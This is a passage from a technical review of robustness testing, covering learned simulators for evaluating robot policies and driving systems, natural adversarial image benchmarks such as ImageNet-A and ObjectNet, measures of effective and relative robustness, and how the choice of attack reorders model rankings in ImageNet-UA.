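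Majumdar and colleagues tested this with two policies for picking up objects that each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. They staged twelve changed conditions: three colours of light, three table backgrounds, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Over more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART also ranked the twelve conditions well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. It correctly predicted that changing the table height, which lowered the real success rate to about 10%, would do far more harm than a person standing nearby.

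The team considers the larger error roughly within the noise of measuring a success rate from about 20 trials. That seems generous, because sampling noise in the trials and the 100 edited images would produce an average error of about 0.10 at most. This matches the error for the better policy but is only half the error for the other.

Each of the two stages can also fail on its own. The generator changed the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and it edited each camera's image independently, so an added object could have one shape from above and another from the wrist camera. To test the anomaly detector alone, Majumdar and colleagues gave it real photographs of the changed conditions. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with the edited images, though the test used only a fifth as many photographs as edited images. Better image editing might therefore not improve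 the predictions. RoboART also can't predict the effect of a change that doesn't show up in the camera images, such as a heavier object.

The predictions were still useful for choosing training data. The team collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had ranked worst for one policy, then retrained the policy with them. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five with other colours of light and background. Retraining on three randomly chosen conditions would show how much of this improvement came from the predictions rather than from more varied data.

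### A video model as the simulator

A world model, or learned simulator, predicts what the cameras will show after each movement. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movement, the world model generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. Testers don't have to specify each object's shape or physics, so they can add an object by editing the first image.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a world model that Google DeepMind built by further training its video generator, Veo 2, on robot data. The model generates four camera views at once. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

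For one policy, they tested four kinds of change: a new background, a small distracting toy, a large one, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They edited these into the first image and recreated the same scenes with real objects. Across the four kinds of change, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. As the world model predicted, the two kinds of toy lowered success the least and the unfamiliar object lowered it the most. But the comparison covers only four kinds of change, and two unrelated lists of four random numbers have a correlation of at least 0.86 about one time in 14.

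The team also reported the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how costly a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For any two items i and j, which can be policies or kinds of change:

violation(i, j) = the difference between their real success rates if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 if it ranks them correctly

The tester averages each item's largest violation. Suppose policies A, B and C have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%. If the simulator swaps A and B in its ranking, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the score is about 0.07. If it swaps B and C, the score is about 0.27, because choosing C over B would lower the success rate much more than choosing B over A. Zero is a perfect score. The score across the four kinds of change was 0.06, so the ranking mistakes involved small real differences.

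This score doesn't measure whether the predicted success rates are accurate. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still score zero. The Veo model predicted success rates that were too low in both normal and changed scenes, so a developer could use it to choose between policies but not to decide whether one is reliable enough to deploy.

The team also searched for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard and some ambiguity, used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones, and let the policy act in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These results are direct evidence that a learned simulator can reveal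 real failures, but they are selected examples. Estimating how many simulated failures are false alarms would also require knowing how many the team recreated and how many of those did not recur.

False alarms are a realistic concern. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. The team says contact with small objects is still difficult. Each episode lasted only eight seconds.

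### What recurs in reality

Several studies report that simulators can rank robot policies well. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator ranked eight policies in nearly the same order as a leaderboard of real trials, using 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *SimFoundry* (2026) generates scenes for a conventional simulator and reports an average correlation of 0.911 with real success rates and a rank-violation score of 0.018. The correlation for an earlier system tested on the same policies was more than 0.59 lower, so simulators don't always agree closely with real trials.

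Learned simulators can overestimate or underestimate success rates. The one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave slightly higher scores than reality, whereas the Veo model gave lower ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) found that errors can also be larger for better policies. One learned simulator underestimated the success rates of the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while PrimeSim's own simulator stayed within 7 points for every policy. *PrimeSim* compared both with a conventional simulator, so these figures leave out any gap between that simulator and a real robot.

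A simulator can rank policies correctly and still misrepresent how they fail. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84. But one policy, which put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, did it differently in simulation than in reality. For falsification, representing failures accurately matters more than ranking policies correctly, because the purpose is to find particular failures and the conditions that cause them.

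*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines which kinds of change cause failures. The study tested five policies on nine tasks in three conventional simulators and on a real robot, with 1,115 trials on the robot. The table shows how sensitive the policies were to each kind of change. Each policy's scores run from 0 for the least harmful change to 1 for the most harmful, and the table gives the average over the policies.

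| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual changes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Object layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

In REALM, the kinds of change had the same order of difficulty as on the real robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on object layout first, although unfamiliar objects did the most harm in reality. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the instructions changed, but its ranking under visual changes had no correlation with the real one. A simulator that is reliable for one kind of change may therefore be useless for another. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only five real trials per task for each kind of change.

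In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of simulated failures, comparing seven learned simulators with a conventional one, RoboTwin. They looked for pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, for example because an object had moved four centimetres. They selected 60 such pairs, measured the success rates again with new runs, and then tested the same policies in the learned simulators.

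The learned simulators understated the change in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Even the best simulator for each kind of change picked the worse of two scenes only 59% to 76% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for a repeat of the reference runs.

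A search in such a simulator could miss the point at which the real robot starts to fail. The pairs were chosen from places where success changes sharply, so 95.2% is not the error rate for ordinary scenes. But falsification tries to find these sharp changes. The 420 comparisons also share the same 60 pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent comparisons would be.

Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the learned simulators with a real humanoid robot, the G1, which swept up trash and collected clothes. They divided each task into four stages and recorded how often the robot failed in each. The simulated failure rates differed from the real ones by a total of 34 to 83 percentage points across the four stages, depending on the simulator. The simulator with the smallest error for sweeping did not have the smallest error for collecting clothes. The team tested small changes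 to a scene only in simulation, so the results don't show whether the sharp drops occur at the same points on a real robot.

The hand and laptop scenes in the Veo study are still the most direct evidence from a learned simulator. A stronger test would use the track study's design on a larger scale, staging random samples of both simulated failures and simulated successes. With 100 independent failures instead of eight runs of two cases, a recurrence rate of 62.5% would have a margin of error of about ten points.

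### Rare scenes on demand

Driving companies already use learned simulators for events too rare or dangerous to stage. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs real driving scenes in which a model failed, varies how the surrounding traffic behaves and trains the model on the resulting scenes. This reduced collisions by up to 45.5% on a large industrial simulation platform. The retrained system then drove about 200 kilometres on roads in Shanghai without a human having to take over. The road test is too short to confirm the improvement, because a system that needed help every 67 kilometres on average would still complete a drive of that length without help about 5% of the time.

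Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the car's driving, for example to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe a change in words, such as snow or a different time of day. The model can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

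Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The announcement doesn't report how often failures in these scenes also occur on real roads, and most of the scenes would be impractical to test physically. Waymo could instead simulate common scenes that it can also stage on a track, and measure how closely the results match. However, results from robot simulators suggest that a simulator that matches reality for one kind of change may not match it for another.

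The risk that elephants add depends on how often cars meet them, which even a perfect simulation of an elephant would not show. Waymo can estimate how often its cars meet wrong-way drivers and fallen furniture from its records of nearly 200 million driverless miles, but these records are much less informative about the rarest events. A situation that arises on average once every 100 million miles has about a one in seven chance of not appearing in the records at all.

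## Unaltered photographs that models get wrong

Every failure found by searching unaltered photographs can occur in reality, provided that the reference label is right, because the scene existed and a camera recorded it. A failure found in a simulator may not recur in reality, and a failure under optimised noise requires somebody to add the noise.

A tester can find these natural adversarial examples by running the model on an archive of photographs and keeping the errors. But a set that contains only the errors doesn't show how rare they were.

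### Filtering an archive

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a widely used collection called ImageNet-A. They filtered photographs from public websites in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between two of them would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle.
2. They downloaded pictures that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled with these classes.
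3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a popular classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if any crop got the right answer, or if either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. They kept each particular confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times.
5. They picked out by hand the clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Keeping only those the classifiers got wrong left 8,925, and limiting repeats of the same confusion reduced that to 1,452, from which the team picked 80. The full set has 7,500 pictures across all classes. The team estimates that people label about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, gets about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

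The dragonfly counts are not failure rates. The final 80 photographs are about one in a thousand of the downloads, but the team could have picked hundreds more with more time. The 8,925 are 11% of the downloads, but they include pictures with wrong labels and exclude any picture with even one correctly classified crop. The photographs that people upload to a nature website are also not a random sample of what a deployed camera would record.

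The manual check in the last step is essential because a search for disagreements between model and label also collects pictures with wrong labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 of ImageNet's test pictures. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, scored 90.1% with the old labels and 90.0% with the new ones, but it was right under both sets on only 84.4% of the pictures. By subtraction, 57% of its apparent errors under the old labels disappeared under the new ones. In those cases the new labels matched its answer, or the annotators found that no ImageNet class fitted the picture, which the team counted as correct. An automatic search would have reported all of these as natural adversarial examples.

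After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers often relied on the background. The classifiers associated snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and feeders with hummingbirds. Predictions for a swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, depending on the video frame.

### A test made from one model's mistakes

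A model's accuracy on a filtered set depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the model that did the filtering. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 photographs, and the 100 that the filtering model gets wrong become the test.

| Model | Errors in the archive | Errors on the filtered 100 | Accuracy in the archive | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering model | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
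| Model B | 100 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 92% | 30% |

Model B is no better than the filtering model on the archive, but it scores 50% on the test because its mistakes differ from the filtering model's. Model C is the best of the three on the archive but scores lower than Model B on the test.

The same effect appears in ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted many classifiers' scores on ImageNet-A against their ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker models scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above the bend, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The test therefore makes models at or below ResNet-50's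 level look almost completely unable to classify the images, and it exaggerates the progress of the models just above that level.

Selecting images that ResNet-50 got wrong can't explain all of the low scores. If other models' mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, a classifier with 90% accuracy on ordinary test images would also get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The larger of two vision transformers, a different kind of network, scored only 28.2%. Since people can label most of the pictures, the networks probably shared real weaknesses.

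These weaknesses were hard to remove through training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the other 20%. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data raised accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%, and a deeper network with redesigned layers reached 22.4%. Adversarial training against pixel noise lowered accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. This is weak evidence that such training does harm, because the difference is only about 37 photographs and both scores are near zero.

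### Photographs taken to order

Testers can avoid the bias of a filtering model by deciding what to photograph before running any model on the pictures. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, a phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, which gives 600 combinations. The app showed an animated box turning into the required position, then laid the box over the camera view so that the worker could line up the object.

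The team collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen displaying the object. To avoid favouring easy pictures, the checkers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules.

ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. For those classes, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, although the objects in ObjectNet are mostly central, unobstructed and free of clutter. The newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap remained large.

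ObjectNet is a search over semantic settings, like the searches with a 3D renderer, but its images are real photographs. It also gives an average over a stated distribution instead of a worst case. A household robot would encounter a different distribution, since chairs, for example, are rarely upside down in bathrooms. The poses are only accurate to about 20°, some are difficult even for people, and the method excludes objects that are too large, fragile or dangerous to turn over.

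### The worst frame of a video

Neighbouring frames of a video can look the same to a person and still get different labels from a classifier. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used this to build a natural counterpart of the norm ball. They picked a random frame, called the anchor, from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four expert annotators removed frames with the wrong label or a visible change in motion, background or blur. This left a median of 20 similar frames per anchor.

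The score uses the worst frame in each group:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − average over anchors of (maximum over similar frames b of error(f(b), y))

The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Replacing the similar frames with all the images in a norm ball would give the usual measure of robustness to pixel noise.

The median accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers fell by 15.0 points on the video set ImageNet-Vid-Robust and by 13.2 points on another, YTBB-Robust. Human review showed that dissimilarity between frames was not the main cause. For one classifier, removing dissimilar and mislabelled frames reduced the drop by only 1.8 points on the first set and 1.1 points on the second.

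The number of frames affects the result. A classifier that made errors on a random 1% of frames would misclassify at least one frame in a set of 20 about 18% of the time. Real errors are less independent, but brief errors can still cause a large drop in accuracy. These may be harmless in a system that combines its answers over several frames, such as a car that remembers a traffic sign, but dangerous in one that brakes in response to a single frame.

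Training on video frames raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the anchors in YTBB-Robust from 57.0% to 91.4%, but its worst-frame accuracy was still 9.4 points lower than its anchor accuracy. A larger network hardened against pixel noise had a worst-frame accuracy of 43.2%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50's 43.8%. Its smaller drop from anchor accuracy, 10.4 points compared with 13.2, makes it look more stable, but it started from only 53.6%.

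### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced two measures to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy after a distribution shift. They first fit a curve β to models trained without any special robustness method, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The effective robustness of a model f is:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

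A model on the curve scores zero, and a positive score means that it handles the shifted data better than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some robustness method, with the same kind of model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. They call A more robust because it loses 5 points and B loses 14, even though B is more accurate on both tests.

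The size of the drop alone doesn't give effective robustness, which also requires β. Taori and colleagues fit a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line is:

logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 0.75

An ordinary model with 80% on the standard test should then score 65.4% on the shifted data, and one with 90% should score 81.0%. Model A's effective robustness is 75 − 65.4 = +9.6 points, and B's is 76 − 81.0 = −5.0 points. If A were a hardened version of B, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The hardening would have lowered accuracy on both kinds of data, even though A scores higher on the shifted data than its standard accuracy predicts.

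A buyer choosing between A and B should take B, unless the deployment involves a harsher shift than the test. A researcher might learn more from A, because whatever makes it steady could perhaps be combined with higher accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore call a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### What 204 models showed

The same team tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. Most were synthetic, with software adding noise, blur, fog or an optimised attack to existing pictures. Seven were natural shifts that used only unmodified images: ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, the two video sets scored by their worst frames, the same two sets scored only on their anchor frames, and ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 repeats the original ImageNet test with new photographs, which other researchers collected by closely following the old procedure.

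Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and very few models did noticeably better than predicted. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Even a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation, so neither synthetic test was much use for identifying models that would do better than predicted on new photographs.

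There was little effective robustness to predict, though. The best of the more accurate models were only about two points above the curve, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. ImageNetV2 may also be a mild shift. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on it, but Logan Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of this drop to statistical bias in how the set was built, and estimated the corrected drop at 3.6 points.

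Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

Models trained against norm-bounded noise were an exception on the two video sets. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense, since both kinds of test check whether a model gives the same answer for images that look alike. But among ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the models with this training were, on average, less accurate on the worst frames than those without it.

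A second exception involves ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One model that combined training against pixel noise with a noise-removing design gained on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

### When synthetic changes do help

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, reached a different conclusion about synthetic tests. The team trained a ResNet-50 with two kinds of artificial distortion. AugMix blends simple edits of a picture, and DeepAugment passes the picture through an image-processing network with scrambled internal workings. Together they cut the error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error rate on normal pictures of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so higher ordinary accuracy can't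 explain the gain. In their own analysis, Taori and colleagues credit the combination with 11.2 points of effective robustness on this set.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 real blurry photographs by searching Flickr for "blurry" with object names. Every method that helped against computer-generated corruptions also helped on these photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that a synthetic benchmark can stand in for real corruptions.

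Their results on the other two datasets were less encouraging. Classifiers trained to recognise types of shop in North American street photographs made errors on 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of pictures from France. The best of the four distortion methods they tried reduced the error rate on the French pictures only to 55.4%. On clothing photographed at other sizes and angles, or partly hidden, no method did much better than its accuracy on ordinary photographs would explain.

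The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions, which emphasised different shifts. Both teams found that no method helps everywhere. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and distorting textures plausibly teaches a network to rely less on them, which helps it recognise an embroidered dog. But it is hard to think of a pixel distortion that would make a Texan pharmacy look like a French one. A synthetic test is therefore most likely to predict performance on a natural shift that changes the same features of the image.

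Training against pixel noise gave mixed results even on ImageNet-R. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, the hardened model's error rate was 43.5 points higher on the renditions than on normal images, while the ordinary ResNet-50's was 56.0 points higher. But the hardened model got 68.6% of the renditions wrong, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary one, so its relative robustness was −4.7 points. Other models may therefore not show the gain that Taori and colleagues found for one model.

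### Raw scores on the road

Evidence from driving scenes seems to favour synthetic tests more strongly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same set of street photographs. It compared their scores on 15 synthetic corruptions of similar photographs with their scores on real pictures taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

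| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on the whole, though not for every condition. Artificial snow worked well although it didn't look much like real snow. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because changing the brightness of a daytime photograph doesn't add headlights, glare or deep shadows.

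The correlations of 0.759 and 0.24 are compatible because they measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, which reflect everything that makes one model better than another. Taori and colleagues first removed the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. If scores on synthetic and real weather each correlated at 0.87 with accuracy in clear weather and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. A synthetic test could then rank models quite well for bad weather without measuring anything specific to weather.

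Someone choosing between finished models needs only the raw correlation. If models that score better in artificial snow also tend to score better in real snow, the reason doesn't matter much, although a clear-weather test might work as well and take less effort. The adjusted correlation matters to someone who is deciding whether to train a model on artificial snow, or who claims that a snow test measures something ordinary accuracy doesn't.

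The differences between conditions suggest that general quality isn't the whole explanation. If it were, and the tests were equally precise, artificial fog should predict real fog about as well as artificial snow predicts real snow. As with the robot simulators, though, a test that ranks models correctly can still give scores that are too high or too low.

### Vision-language models on the old sets

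Many current vision models learn from captioned pictures from the web instead of ImageNet's labels. To classify a photograph, they compare it with the names of the possible classes and choose the closest match. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for several such models, including its own and versions of Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
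|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, small | 76.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The best model's 92.6% on ImageNet-A is slightly above the rough estimate of 90% for people. This doesn't mean that these pictures are now easier than normal ones, because ImageNet-A has only 200 deliberately distinct classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them hard to tell apart. But the steep recovery that Taori and colleagues described is still visible. From the smallest to the largest Perception Encoder, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet and 30.2 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, whose images were not filtered for a model's mistakes, even the largest model still scored 5.2 points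 lower than on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A has thus lost much of its value as a test of the strongest models. A tester who wants natural adversarial examples for these models would have to repeat the search with one of them as the filter. The size of the shift also depends on a model's training data. *Perception Encoder*'s largest model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images, which probably include many more unusual views and backgrounds than ImageNet does. They could also include some of the test photographs, since those came from public websites. Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for models trained on such web data, because Taori and colleagues fitted their curve to classifiers trained on ImageNet.

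Hardening models against pixel noise still doesn't seem to help on natural photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, including ordinary versions of CLIP and versions hardened by fine-tuning on attacked images. The hardened versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than the ordinary ones, and SigLIP 2 did best overall. The comparison covers six hardened models and only three of OpenAI's original CLIP models, so differences in size or design may account for part of the gap.

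Chat models are harder to evaluate because they answer in free text. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 77.2% on ImageNet and 71.6% on ImageNetV2, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.8% and 75.8%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

How a chat model is prompted and scored can change its measured accuracy more than switching to a new set of photographs does. Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision, an open chat model, the full list of 1,000 classes and marked any answer outside the list as wrong. It scored 43.4% on the original labels. The score rose to 52.7% when they matched answers outside the list to the nearest class, and to 62.0% when they let the model name the object freely before matching. This 18.6-point difference is about twice the largest drop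 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 that Ramachandran and colleagues measured for any chat model.

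## How the search space reorders models

A robustness ranking orders models by their scores on an adversarial test. Someone choosing a model may care more about this order than about the scores, but tests with different search spaces can rank the same models differently.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. For n models without ties, the most common version, Spearman's, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

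Here d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. If four models finish first to fourth on one test and the top two swap places on another, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The result is the same whether the swapped models are half a point or thirty points apart, whereas the rank-violation score used for robot simulators accounts for the size of the gap.

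### Kind, size and averaging

Suppose two models have these accuracies under attack:

| Model | Faint noise | Strong noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 35% | 50% |

Model A scores higher on faint noise and model B scores higher on fog, so the order depends on the kind of change. It also depends on how large a change is allowed, because B scores higher than A when the noise is stronger. Even with the tests fixed, the way results are combined can reverse the order. Over faint noise and fog, A has the higher mean (52.5% against 50%), but B's worst result is better than A's (50% against 45%).

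Real benchmarks often vary several of these at once, but Scionis and colleagues changed the rank of most of their defences by varying only the size of the noise. In the ballot study, printing changed the rankings of both the attacks and the classifiers.

### The reversal in ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to test hardened models against attacks that their developers had not trained them on. It uses six:

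- L1 noise, which can make large changes to a few values
- Elastic, which warps the picture
- JPEG, which alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores
- Fog, which optimises the pattern of simulated fog
- Snow, which optimises the intensity and direction of snowflakes
- Gabor, which covers the picture with a striped noise pattern

These attacks differ in strength, so the team normalised the results. For each attack, they tested a model at six sizes and calculated:

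score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

The reference at each size is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against the same attack. A score near 100 therefore means the model does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance. The score on unforeseen attacks is the unweighted mean over the six attacks.

Even this formula implicitly gives some noise sizes more weight than others. For L-infinity noise, the reference accuracies fall from 84.6% at one brightness level to 12.9% at 32 levels. The four smallest sizes account for about 85% of the reference total, so the L-infinity score mostly measures resistance to noise of up to eight levels.

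The table shows some of the results for one network design trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Training strengths are in brightness levels, so an L2 strength of 2,400 is about 9.4 on the scale used earlier, where the usual ImageNet budget is 3.0.

| Trained against | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
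| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L-infinity training strength from 4 to 32 improved the L-infinity score by 16 points and lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by 10.5 points. A developer who tested only L-infinity noise would have seen only the improvement. The L2-trained model scored lower than the strongest L-infinity model on L-infinity noise (79.6 vs. 88.1) but higher on unforeseen attacks (50.7 vs. 31.8).

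Lower ordinary accuracy can't fully explain this reversal. Another model, trained against L2 noise of 4,800, had only 68.3% ordinary accuracy but still scored 50.5 on unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues think that strong L-infinity training fits a model to that kind of noise at the expense of others. But the score on unforeseen attacks hardly changed between strengths of 4 and 8, and most of the drop came at 16 and 32, which are four and eight times the usual ImageNet budget.

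The L2 column also shows that tests with different norms can give different results. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), that such tests give very similar information about robustness. That may be true of lightly hardened models, but the model trained at L-infinity 32 scored 88.1 on one norm and 41.9 on the other. OpenAI also warned that testing too narrow a range of perturbation sizes can reverse the conclusions. For example, one L2-hardened model seemed to resist small elastic warps well but failed under large ones.

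Kang and colleagues report an L-infinity score and a score on unforeseen attacks for 13 models: one undefended, six trained against L-infinity noise and six trained against L2 noise. Across all 13, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.59. The six models with L-infinity scores below 70 rank in the same order on both measures (a correlation of 1), but among the seven above 70 the correlation is −0.64. The L-infinity test therefore separated weak defences from better ones, but was a poor guide for choosing among the better ones. Seven models that differ only in their training attack and its strength are too few to show how common such reversals are.

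### The revised benchmark

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet-UA under the same title, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight attacks. They kept versions of Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor and added Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes the picture blocky. They also replaced the normalised score with mean accuracy at a single medium attack size.

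The reversal between the two norms persisted. A ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity noise of 8/255 had an accuracy of 38.9% under L-infinity noise and 10.0% on the eight attacks, while one trained against L2 noise scored 34.1% and 13.9%. But one attack accounts for the whole of this second difference:

| Attack | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 11.8% | 11.9% |
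| Wood | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Without the JPEG attack, the L-infinity model averages 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%, and each does better on four of the eight attacks. So the result is good evidence that L2 training protects against the JPEG attack, but weak evidence that it protects better against unfamiliar changes in general.

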